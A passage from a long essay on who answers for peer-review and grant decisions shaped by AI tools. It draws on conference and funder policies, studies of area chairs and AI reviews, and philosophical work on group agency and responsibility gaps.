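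Five of the 27 worried that overruling the reviewers might be inappropriate, especially when the reviewers agreed. This is awkward for the view, because the power to overrule is the main reason for holding area chairs responsible. The view can still be right, since someone can have a power and be unsure when to use it, but the worry suggests that conferences should tell area chairs plainly that overruling is part of the job.

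In the interviews, area chairs also described how they choose between reviewers who disagree. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise best matched the paper. Eighteen relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and whose writers joined the discussion. Relying on such reviews was sensible when the interviews took place, in August and September 2023. Now that an LLM can produce length and detail in seconds, an area chair who relies on them could end up trusting a review that took almost no effort.

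The researchers then showed the area chairs mock-ups of four AI tools. Most liked one that colour-coded each argument in a review by topic and marked it as positive or negative. Twelve saw value in a summary of all the reviews, and twelve in a tool that linked each comment to the part of the paper it concerned. Eight were enthusiastic about a score for how well a review met the conference's standards. Seven wanted help with something more mundane, which was chasing late reviewers. (One asked for a robot to hunt them down and beat them.)

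They were warier about letting a summary go straight into a meta-review. Six feared that it would invent content or fail to convey how much each argument mattered. Many thought that it would make area chairs lazy, and that authors deserved more than a digest of the reviews. Participants therefore recommended a tool that made them edit the summary before using it, and suggested letting reviewers check that it represented them fairly. One area chair imagined the colour-coding tool misclassifying a sentence and causing a wrong decision, and asked, "Who will be responsible for such a mistake?" If area chairs answer for the decision, they are responsible for the mistake too, so it is reasonable for them to insist on being able to change the text. However, people who edit a summary may not notice what is wrong with it.

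This is a small study of volunteers. The researchers emailed 540 people and 27 took part, all of them AI specialists, who may be more sceptical of AI than other editors. Their opinions of the tools are also three years old. The differences in how these editors work probably have less to do with AI and are less likely to have dated.

### Giving area chairs something to lose

NeurIPS has started to hold area chairs to account, as conferences previously did only with reviewers. Its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program" and introduces a pilot with two new measures. Under one of them, area chairs who have also submitted papers cannot see the reviews of those papers until they finish all their assigned meta-reviews, and nor can their co-authors. The delay ends no later than two days before authors' replies are due, so an area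 chair who is very late can leave their co-authors only two days to respond.

Under the other measure, which concerns quality, the program chairs may sanction an area chair who writes "demonstrably poor" meta-reviews despite support, or who fails to engage with reviewers. The scientific integrity chair and ethics board look at the case first. Sanctions could include a ban from future conferences or rejection of the area chair's own papers.

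Withholding the reviews should get meta-reviews in on time, but an area chair could meet the deadline by pasting in an AI summary the evening before. It also has no effect on area chairs who have no papers at the conference. In principle, the threat of sanctions covers these cases, but someone still has to notice the bad meta-reviews.

Another part of the same pilot may do more for authors. NeurIPS asks area chairs to write a short meta-review before the authors reply, listing the concerns that could decide the outcome. NeurIPS describes this as effectively a promise to the authors about what happens next. In the laboratory's case, an area chair who relied on the reviewer would have to list the missing control as critical, and the laboratory could answer with a page number before the paper was rejected. The area chair would have to think about the reviews earlier, but NeurIPS expects the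 final meta-review to be a quick edit in most cases.

### Where editors have little control

Workload is the most common complaint. ICML 2026 had about 14 submissions for every area chair. Spending ten minutes on each would take a little over two hours, and spending 45 minutes would take more than ten, all unpaid and on top of a normal job. Arous and colleagues interviewed some area chairs who had handled more than 20 papers for one conference. Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?* describes a debate in which the complaint was that editors are becoming "accidental governors of AI" without shared standards, suitable tools or extra resources.

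This is a good argument against expecting editors to verify every sentence in every review, but it is much less persuasive for the one objection that gets a paper rejected. An editor can leave twenty minor complaints unchecked and still look into that objection. The job is much more manageable if editors answer only for the objections they relied on.

This view is harder to apply when several people share the decision, as they do at larger journals and conferences. ICMJE writes about "the editor" as though there were only one. Program officers at research funders are in a similar position. It seems most natural for each person to answer for their own step, so that the area chair answers for the meta-review and the program chairs for accepting it, but then nobody answers for the whole decision unless the rules name someone.

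One reason to hold the editor responsible is that the editor chooses the reviewers. In *Rethinking peer review in the AI era with responsibility and transparency* (Panda, 2025), Francesco Mangano, editor-in-chief of the *Digital Dentistry Journal*, describes his role as matching the right reviewer with the right paper. At large conferences, software does most of the matching, so this reason is much weaker there.

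Some decisions may also be made before an editor sees the manuscript. Elsevier's own teams use AI in technical and research integrity checks on submissions. If one of these checks wrongly flagged a paper and staff returned it to the authors, an editor who never saw the paper could hardly explain the decision, although Elsevier's policy makes editors accountable for the whole editorial process. COPE used the example of a journal that automatically rejects manuscripts when software finds overlapping text. Its recommendations would rule this out because no editor is involved, but an editor who approves a list of fifty flagged manuscripts without opening any of them is only nominally involved.

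Publishers often choose the tools as well. COPE recommended that publishers let people test AI tools before relying on them, explain how the tools reach their recommendations, and share any known biases. This suggests a fairly sensible division, with the publisher answering for the quality of the tool and the editor for how much they relied on it. How much to expect of the editor then depends on whether they could have checked the output. Few editors could repeat an image-manipulation detector's analysis, but any editor can read the reviews instead of a summary of them.

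### Refusing to sign

Defenders of the view can reply that nobody has to sign a decision they haven't been able to make properly. An editor who is short of time can ask for more, find another reviewer or pass the paper to a colleague. An editor who lacks the power to change a decision can send it to someone who has that power, with a note that the central objection is unverified. An editor who signs without doing any of these things has vouched for the decision and can't later use lack of time as an excuse.

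This is a strong reply when the problem is a single paper. A journal can usually wait another two weeks, and most authors would rather have a late decision than a careless one. It also lets the people in charge know that something is wrong. NeurIPS has a version of this, since it expects area chairs to contact their senior area chair about extenuating circumstances, including reviewers who don't respond.

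Refusing to sign works less well when the whole system is overloaded. Conferences have fixed dates, and if a tenth of ICML's area chairs had refused, the program chairs would have had to find new people for roughly 2,500 papers. Editors who depend on a publisher for their income, or on a conference for their reputation, may feel that they can't refuse. Refusing also doesn't help when a screening tool rejects a manuscript before the editor has anything to sign. In these cases, the person who set the workload or installed the tool has more to explain than the editor.

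### The missing control again

The editor in the laboratory's case recommended rejection based on an AI summary and, on this view, has to answer for that even though the reviewer introduced the mistake. Under ICMJE's general rules, the editor had probably met the duty to give the reviewer the supplement, but may not have met the duty to ensure a proper assessment of the reviewer's comments. The missing control was the first item in the summary, and the editor could have checked it without special expertise just by opening the supplement.

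The case would be different if the reviewer had objected that the laboratory ran the *wrong* control for that cell type. An editor from a neighbouring field might have been unable to judge this without asking another expert. The editor would still have to explain the decision on appeal, but it would be unfair to blame them for believing a specialist.

The summary may itself be a problem, because Elsevier's policy doesn't list summarising reviews among the uses it permits and forbids editors to share confidential manuscript content with outside tools. Reviews nearly always contain such content. Even if the tool was the journal's own, the editor should tell the laboratory about it. To answer the appeal honestly, the editor would state that one reviewer raised the objection, that an AI tool put it at the top of the list, and that the editor didn't check the supplement. The editor should also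 correct the summary.

However, the editor cannot withdraw the rejection alone, and can only send the editorial committee the page number and ask it to think again.

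## The view that the committee or institution answers

The editorial committee that confirmed the laboratory's rejection can also reverse it, so the complaint about the missing control eventually reaches the committee. Some people think that the committee that votes on a decision, or the journal, conference or funder that set it up, is responsible for explaining and correcting that decision, whoever made the mistake. COPE took a version of this view in 2021, when it held publishers accountable for editorial decisions.

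The main argument is that institutions buy or permit the AI tools and decide how much work each person gets, which reviewers and editors cannot control. For example, Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*, reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was down to 65% of its February 2025 staffing a year later. NSF's 2025 memo to staff, *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, strongly encouraged program officers, who recommend which proposals to fund, to set aside low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion. It also said they were expected to make the most of NSF's automated tools, especially those that identify proposals to return unreviewed. A program officer who misses something may have been careless, but did not choose these working conditions.

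Institutions can also make corrections that no individual could. When someone leaked the identities of ICLR's reviewers and authors, people began reporting threats and attempts at collusion. ICLR reset every score to its value before the authors replied, froze the discussion, gave each submission a new area chair and extended the deadline for meta-reviews. Institutions also outlast the people who work for them, which matters if an error comes to light after the editor has left.

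In a recent British case, there was no reviewer to hold responsible. CRANE is a research network supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported in September that CRANE had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person looked at them. Ten days later, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that CRANE would look again at every application. Academics criticised UKRI as well as CRANE, although it was CRANE that had used the tool. The new review can correct the decisions even if nobody works out why the tool rejected a particular proposal.

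*Accountability in peer review and responsibility*, a guide from the European University Institute (EUI) Library, argues that an algorithm cannot answer for a decision, so the people and institutions that allow its use must. The guide recommends that publishers, scientific committees, universities and funders share responsibility for choices made through AI tools, but also warns that AI may dilute responsibility. Sharing it among four kinds of institution could easily make that worse unless each knows which part is its own.

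### Whether a group can own a verdict

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right, because they have goals, form judgements and act on them fairly consistently. This doesn't require a group mind or group feelings. On their view, a committee's responsibility can be more than the sum of its members' responsibilities. They consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about the options, and controls which one it takes. A journal could meet all three conditions, unlike a crowd at a bus stop.

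Their best-known argument uses a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a journal accepts a paper if and only if its method is sound and its result is important. Three committee members, Ada, Ben and Cara, each judge both conditions and decide accordingly whether the paper should be accepted.

| | Is the method sound? | Is the result important? | Accept the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
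| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each member is consistent, but different majorities hold that the method is sound, that the result is important, and that the journal should reject the paper, even though soundness and importance are the journal's two requirements.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group answers if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A committee that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. For example, it may have to let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others.

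The members can vote on the two requirements and let the conclusion follow, in which case the journal accepts the paper although Ben and Cara both think it should not. If they vote only on the outcome, the journal rejects the paper, but there is no reason for rejecting it that most members accept. List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which the group votes provisionally, notices the conflict, and discusses which of its answers to change.

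If the committee votes on the requirements, the acceptance belongs to the committee in a fairly strong sense, since two of its three members would have voted to reject. If it votes on the outcome, Ben and Cara can each explain their own vote, but the authors would get contradictory explanations, with Ben saying that the method was fine and Cara saying that the result was important. A rejection letter that listed both complaints would be misleading, because only one of the three members supported each complaint. An LLM drafting the letter from the members' notes could easily produce a coherent explanation that the committee never believed.

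This is a good argument that a verdict can belong to a group without simply being the verdict of its members. List and Pettit think the members can still be responsible for their own parts in what the group does. They hold the group responsible as well because each member may have a decent excuse, and people could otherwise organise themselves so that everyone always has one. It is hard to know how often real committees split like this, since many vote only on the outcome. The argument also leaves a practical problem, since a committee can write to the authors only through one of its members.

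### When the conference supplies the AI review

AAAI-26 is probably the best example of an institution taking charge of the AI itself. It added a labelled AI review, without a score, to every paper in full review. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs, nearly three times as many as AAAI-25.

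Biswas and colleagues describe the system that wrote the AI reviews. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. The team inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before running the rest. Another automated check looked for problems such as ethical concerns or clues to the authors' identities, and a person examined its critical findings. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost with free credits.

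AAAI's Executive Council, Conference Committee and Ethics Committee oversaw the design and use of the system, along with the AAAI-26 Program Committee. The organisers saved logs from every stage for auditing. If an AI review misread an equation, an area chair might notice, but only the organisers could find out why and prevent it from happening again. This makes it natural for the institution to answer for the quality of the AI reviews.

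The organisers sent a voluntary survey to authors and everyone on the committee, and received 5,834 responses. Each response rated one review, so this isn't a count of people. Of the responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones, and only 25 came from area chairs. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2.

AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that respondents had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). They did worse at keeping minor issues in proportion (by 0.38), avoiding technical errors of their own (0.22) and avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The AI reviews were useful to 53.9% of respondents and not useful to 20.2%. A larger share, 61.5%, expected them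 to be useful in future.

In 46.6% of responses, committee members agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but in 49.4% they agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The organisers found a similar weakness when they planted errors in 783 versions of papers from the previous conference. The system caught only 64% of the errors, although a single prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%.

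The survey results could be too favourable, since people chose whether to respond. Fewer than 9% of the 22,977 AI reviews got any response, even if each response concerned a different review. The comparison with human reviews may also favour the AI reviews, because different groups gave most of the responses. Committee members gave 71% of those about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of those about human reviews, and authors may be harsher on a reviewer who has just helped to reject their paper. However, Biswas and colleagues found that committee members preferred the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

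Few committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but some commenters worried that AI reviews could mislead decision-makers. Authors whose papers reached the second round could reply to the AI review before the final decision. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round saw it only with the rejection, too late to correct a mistake. AAAI can explain how its system works in general, but whether an AI error led to one of these rejections depends on how a particular committee member interpreted the review.

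### Too many decisions for the people at the top

Program chairs at a large conference can't close this gap by looking at every case themselves. ICLR 2026 accepted or rejected 13,763 papers, using 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. At ten minutes each, those decisions would take about 2,300 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Four program chairs, the number at ICML, would each need about 14 weeks. Ten minutes might be enough to read the meta-review and skim the reviews, but it is far too little to judge the paper.

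The chairs can personally handle a narrower job. ICLR used software to find references that seemed not to exist, but it often raised false alarms. Area chairs looked at the flagged references, and then the program chairs checked them all by hand, so at least three people examined each affected paper. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fake references and let the authors appeal. The chairs can answer for those rejections in detail, but for most of the other 8,408 rejections they can realistically answer only for how they set up the process.

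### What funders ask of reviewers and of themselves

Funders have mostly focused on what reviewers may do with AI. The European Research Council (ERC) has the most carefully worked-out rules. In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), its Scientific Council forbids reviewers to delegate the understanding or evaluation of a proposal, even to a model that runs on their own computer and leaks nothing. A reviewer can't read a summary instead of the proposal, edit a first draft that an AI tool wrote, or ask a tool whether a finished review has missed anything important. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language and look up background information. They may also have a secure tool turn their bullet points into paragraphs, as long as it adds no new judgements. ERC (2026) describes reviewers as "fully responsible" for their assessments.

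UKRI allows less. Its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets reviewers and panel members use generative AI only to refine their language, and bars them from entering any part of an application into a generative AI tool. The NIH ban is the strictest. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) requires reviewers to certify that they will comply with the ban, and extends it to the advisory councils that give the second opinion. NIH (2026) confirmed in May that reviewers still may not use generative AI for their critiques.

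Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) has relaxed its rules on reviewers' use of AI. NHMRC (2023) barred reviewers from putting any part of an application into an AI system to help them assess it. According to NHMRC's *Tracker* (2026), since April 2026 they may use generative AI to make their comments clearer but must rely on their own expertise to evaluate and score applications.

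All four funders want human judgement to remain central, but they put most of the duties on the person reading the proposal. In the policy section on its own responsibilities as a funder, UKRI commits to giving clear guidance and reserves the right to punish misconduct, with penalties up to a permanent ban on applying. It does not promise there to explain decisions that AI influenced. The Estonian Research Council (2025) goes further, promising to ensure that "a human is accountable for each step" of its evaluation process. That promise was easy to make because the council wasn't using AI in evaluation at the time.

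Funders will need to be clearer about their own duties if they start using AI themselves. UKRI began eight reforms in October 2026 as part of a plan to at least halve processing times by 2031. Under these reforms, its staff will test rejecting some applications before review, and programme directors will have more freedom in how they assess proposals. UKRI will also explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial on past applications that compares an AI's conclusions with the decisions people made.

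This is a cautious way to start, since no live application depends on the result. But agreement with past decisions would show only that the AI imitates the panels well, and where the two disagree, the comparison can't show which was right. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan by the government-backed unit that is helping with the trial. The unit plans a set of AI-driven indicators of research quality, including novelty, rigour and impact. A reviewer could hardly vouch for such a score. If a funder relied on one, the people who validated and adopted it would have to answer for it.

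Another reform moves some decisions from the funder to institutions. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, explains that UKRI plans to make more use of limits on applications, usually set per institution. In one doctoral scheme, a research organisation could lead only one application. A researcher whose university picks someone else's proposal has no UKRI decision to appeal and has to ask the university for reasons. Salmon quotes an earlier review of funding practices, which mentions anecdotal evidence that universities may be less experienced at parts of this selection.

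### More discretion for one program officer

NSF has moved the other way, leaving more to one official. Its formal policy notice, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), requires at least two reviewers for most full proposals and allows NSF staff to do one of the reviews. The staff memo a week earlier went much further. It lowered the previous minimum of three reviews and announced that program officers could recommend an award without a panel discussion if the written reviews supported it. Panel members would no longer be able to request discussion of a proposal that the program officer had set aside.

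If NSF can't get two outside reviews, a program officer with the right expertise and no conflict of interest may write one of the two reviews. NSF expects this to be rare, but when it happens, the same person may choose the outside reviewer, write the other review and recommend the outcome. This makes it very easy to work out whom to ask about the recommendation, but it leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

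NSF also treats misuse of AI in reviewing as an individual matter. MeriTalk reported that reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools that NSF has not approved. The 2025 notice extends the definition of research misconduct to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a reviewer commits with an AI tool.

*NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes draft NSF guidance under which senior leaders would review funding recommendations. NSF took comments on a revised draft until 27 November and expects the guidance to take effect in early 2027. A program officer could then have more freedom to reach a recommendation but less say over whether NSF adopts it.

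### How ethics boards record their reasons

Research ethics committees show that a group can answer for a particular case. Under US federal rules, a committee that rejects a study must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond in person or in writing. Its minutes must record how many members voted each way, the basis for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and a summary of how the committee resolved any disputed issues. The committee must keep its records for at least three years.

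These rules don't mention AI and wouldn't require a member to report having read an AI summary instead of the full study plan. But the minutes would show which objection the board had acted on, so the researcher would know what to dispute. If Ada, Ben and Cara had to keep minutes like these, they would probably discover that they disagreed about why they were rejecting the paper.

Ethics boards have had little to do with AI in peer review so far. In the AAAI-26 pilot, for example, boards at two American universities and one Canadian university reviewed only the design of the survey.

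### Answering for the process but not the case

The most serious problem with this view is that an institution can answer every general question truthfully while nobody explains an individual case. After its leak, ICLR compared the new area chairs' decisions with those of earlier years, found a similar relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. This is decent evidence about the conference as a whole, but it would mean little to an author who was winning over a sceptical reviewer when the discussion froze, and whose new area chair had to guess how the discussion would have ended.

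Heavy workloads make individual explanations harder to get. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for the agency's January 2027 round, excluding those from small businesses. Panels will discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half. Applicants whose proposals are discussed will receive a sentence on how far the panel agreed in its vote and a list of the main points that drove the score, instead of a narrative summary of the discussion. NSF has asked for most panel summaries to be no longer than five sentences.

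A list of points would hide a split like the one between Ben and Cara, because it could include the criticisms that the method was doubtful and the result unimportant without showing that most of the panel rejected both. Applicants will still get the written critiques from the three assigned reviewers, but they may not be able to tell how those critiques led to the panel's score.

NIH has also proposed putting each application into one of three broad categories and withholding its final score from the applicant, the advisory council and NIH's own programme staff (*Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). NIH argues that people read too much into small differences between scores, and that staff should pay attention to the substance of the reviews. That argument is reasonable, but the change would make it harder for an applicant to challenge a decision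 that went against a very good score.

It is also unclear what consequences an institution would face, because the ban a conference can impose on a careless reviewer has no obvious equivalent for the conference itself. Public pressure sometimes works, as it did on CRANE, where the AI had rejected half of all proposals and the story reached the press. A laboratory with one wrongly rejected paper is unlikely to get the same attention, so it depends on the institution having an appeals process that looks at individual cases.

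### The committee reopens the file

Suppose the editorial committee in the laboratory's case split as Ada, Ben and Cara did, and rejected the paper by two votes to one. Cara doubted the method only because she believed the control was missing. Ada and Ben also believed it was missing, but thought the other data made up for this. Once the laboratory points to the page of the supplement that describes the control, Cara has no reason left to reject the paper, and the vote becomes two to one in favour.

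So the LLM's false claim decided the outcome, even though most of the committee thought the method was sound. If the committee had recorded its members' views on the method but not how each member voted, someone handling the appeal might conclude that the mistake had made no difference. To correct the decision properly, the committee needs to know what each member relied on.

Unlike the reviewer or editor, the journal can hold a new vote even if the editor has left, and it can check whether the same summarising tool has put unverified claims at the top of other files. It can also require someone to confirm any claim of a missing experiment before the committee votes. If it chose the tool or gave its editors too little time, it should admit this to the laboratory.

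The laboratory would still want to know why nobody opened the supplement. The journal can apologise on everyone's behalf, but to explain what happened it has to ask the reviewer, the editor and each committee member, who may all say they thought someone else had checked.

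## The view that shared decisions leave responsibility spread or missing

Some philosophers think that when many people and a piece of software produce a decision together, responsibility can be spread over all of them or missing altogether. For example, if the reviewer, the editor and every committee member thought that someone else had checked, the laboratory may never find one person who should answer for the rejection. By contrast, people who would hold the reviewer, the editor or the institution responsible disagree about who should answer, but they all expect to find somebody.

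### Four older barriers

The worry is older than LLMs. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it. The first is the problem of many hands, which Thompson had already found in government. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for any particular one. The third is that people blame the computer and stop looking for a responsible person. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products but refuse liability for the harm those products cause.

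All four can occur in peer review. A reviewer can excuse an invented objection by saying that LLMs sometimes make things up, or that the software wrote that sentence. The company that sold the journal its summarising tool may profit from it without owing anything to a rejected author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that Nissenbaum was one of several authors who tried to draw attention back to whether someone has to answer for what happened. Having someone answer matters more to the laboratory than compensation, because it mostly wants an explanation and a new decision.

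Nissenbaum's barriers are habits and business practices, which people could change. A more pessimistic argument followed eight years later.

### When nobody can predict the machine

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the traditional condition that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not ordinarily do that.

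Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody else controlled the lift. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

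The LLMs that reviewers use don't quite fit this description, since developers usually finish training a model before they release it. But another part of Matthias's argument still applies. People can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system, whereas they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. The company behind the reviewer's LLM could not have known that it would accuse this laboratory of skipping a control.

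In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea. One example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Matthias argues that if every such machine had an expert to supervise it, nobody would need the machine. This doesn't apply to peer review, where the reviewer is the expert and can search a supplement for a control experiment the AI says is missing far more quickly than they could write a review. Matthias's responsibility gap is more plausible where checking is impractical, for example if a journal returns a manuscript because an image detector flagged it and nobody can work out why.

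### Blaming the nearest person

People usually find someone to blame even when nobody had full control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often blame the human operator closest to the accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

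One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the pumps that would have helped. Newspapers reported human error and gave less attention to the design of the control room, or to the managers who had put up with a recurring fault for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

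The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They put the plane into a stall and never recovered. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that the autopilot's certification covered handing over to a human, so under that certification the autopilot had worked correctly and only the pilots could have failed.

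Elish argues that the operators and pilots were blamed out of proportion to their control, without claiming that they did nothing wrong. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while automation has taken over more and more of the flying. Conference rules that make a reviewer "fully responsible" for a review could likewise expose reviewers to blame out of proportion to their control if organisers expect them to handle more papers than they can manage without an LLM.

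The comparison has limits. The pilots of Flight 447 had less than five minutes, with alarms sounding throughout. The editor in the laboratory's case had an AI summary that put an unverified claim first, which is a little like reading the wrong tank. But the editor could have opened the supplement at any time. A better candidate for a moral crumple zone is an editor who must approve a long list of automated rejections with no practical way to investigate them.

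Moral crumple zones don't always form. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Because of a software error, it could deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician would give another. Nissenbaum saw the case as showing how the involvement of many people can hide the responsibility of key individuals. But the technicians largely escaped blame, and Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If so, a journal that investigates before assigning blame is less likely to blame the wrong party. However, Elish's evidence comes from a handful of well-known accidents, and rejected papers rarely get that kind of publicity.

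### What exactly is missing

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that blame is only one kind of responsibility that can go missing, and that each kind of gap has its own causes. They add that AI didn't create the problem, since large bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without machine learning.

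A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, because nobody had the intention, knowledge or control that blame requires. One example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car, where the driver, the manufacturer, several software suppliers and a regulator all contributed but none of them could have foreseen the result.

A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own reasons to each other. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why the system reached it. The editor in the running case could partly explain the rejection by admitting they had trusted a summary, but probably couldn't explain why the tool put the missing control at the top.

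Public bodies can also have a public accountability gap, when officials cannot explain a decision to a forum in Bovens's sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion in public administration has moved from case workers, who met the people affected, to programmers and data analysts. These specialists often work at private companies, and the public seldom sees their work. Something similar could happen at a research funder that screens proposals with AI. An applicant might reach a helpful member of staff who had no part in choosing the threshold that excluded the proposal.

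The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and pursue the right goals. People may not realise that they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. This gap best fits the case of the missing control. The reviewer, the editor and the committee members could all have opened the supplement, so they don't have the excuses that a culpability gap requires, but none of them thought that opening it was their job.

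Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a technical fix or a new liability law to close every responsibility gap. A perfectly explainable summarising tool would not make anyone open a supplement, and a right to compensation would not do so directly. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and suit human capacities. They only sketch this proposal, and turning it into rules for a journal would take a lot of work.

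### Objections that nobody can defend

Responsibility can also be missing when a rule plainly assigns it. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a 2026 position paper, Hengzhi Ye of Peking University uses the term "unowned judgment" for an AI-shaped judgement that no accountable person or institution is ready to stand behind. A reviewer who submits an LLM's objections without being able to evaluate them is still formally responsible for the review, but can't explain to the editor what the objections mean or why they matter.

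Ye thinks a reviewer can take an objection from an LLM and make it their own by assessing it independently, agreeing with it and being able to defend it. So a complete record of the reviewer's prompts would show where the words came from, but not whether the reviewer owned the judgement, because a reviewer can keep an honest record without understanding what it contains.

The idea also applies to objections that happen to be true. If the laboratory had skipped the control, the reviewer who never opened the supplement would have been right by luck and couldn't have defended the objection if the laboratory had disputed it. Checking only whether reviews are accurate would miss this problem.

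It is hard to tell how common unowned judgements are. Most of the LLM users whom Kim and colleagues surveyed said they would stand behind every claim in their reviews, but that doesn't show they could defend each one. Ye argues from two illustrative cases and doesn't measure anything. The second case draws on interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI from colleagues for fear of seeming lazy or careless. Reviewers who expect a penalty for using an LLM have a similar reason to claim ownership of everything, which could make unowned judgements difficult to measure.

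### Philosophers who deny the gap

A handbook chapter, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides responses to the claim that AI leaves responsibility gaps into three groups: people who doubt that the gaps exist, people who accept them but aren't very concerned, and people who are concerned. The third group is split over whether anyone can fill the gaps.

In a 2019 article about autonomous weapons, Johannes Himmelreich argued that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon does harm. A commander can control whether to send the weapon even without being able to predict what it will do. If this is right, people can be responsible for what happens under their command without directing every step. An editor-in-chief who lets a screening tool reject manuscripts would be in a similar position.

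Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that there is a technological responsibility gap at all. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Blame is only one part of it, and where nobody deserves blame, people can still demand an explanation or insist on changes. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that nobody is responsible because nobody is to blame. It is less help to the laboratory, which already knows that somebody could explain the rejection but doesn't know whom to ask.

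Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges pessimists to be clearer about when responsibility gaps occur and to explain why anybody should worry about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already given a reason not to worry. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, they compared AI failures with the collapse of a bridge whose builders had all taken reasonable care. Nobody is to blame for such a collapse, and society accepts this as long as engineers have reduced the overall risk, kept the risk to each person low and made failures as rare as the technology allows.

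Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this nearly assumes the answer, because the disagreement is about whether anyone can set such standards of care for AI. That reply seems strong for self-driving cars but weaker for peer review. In the laboratory's case, a reasonable standard is easy to state: nobody should report that an experiment is missing without looking through everything the authors submitted. The reviewer did not meet that standard, so there is somebody to blame.

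The doubters therefore seem right about this error. Königs's question about why responsibility gaps matter also has some force for journals, since a wrongly rejected paper can usually go elsewhere, but it has less for an ethics committee that approves a dangerous study.

### A definition precise enough to test

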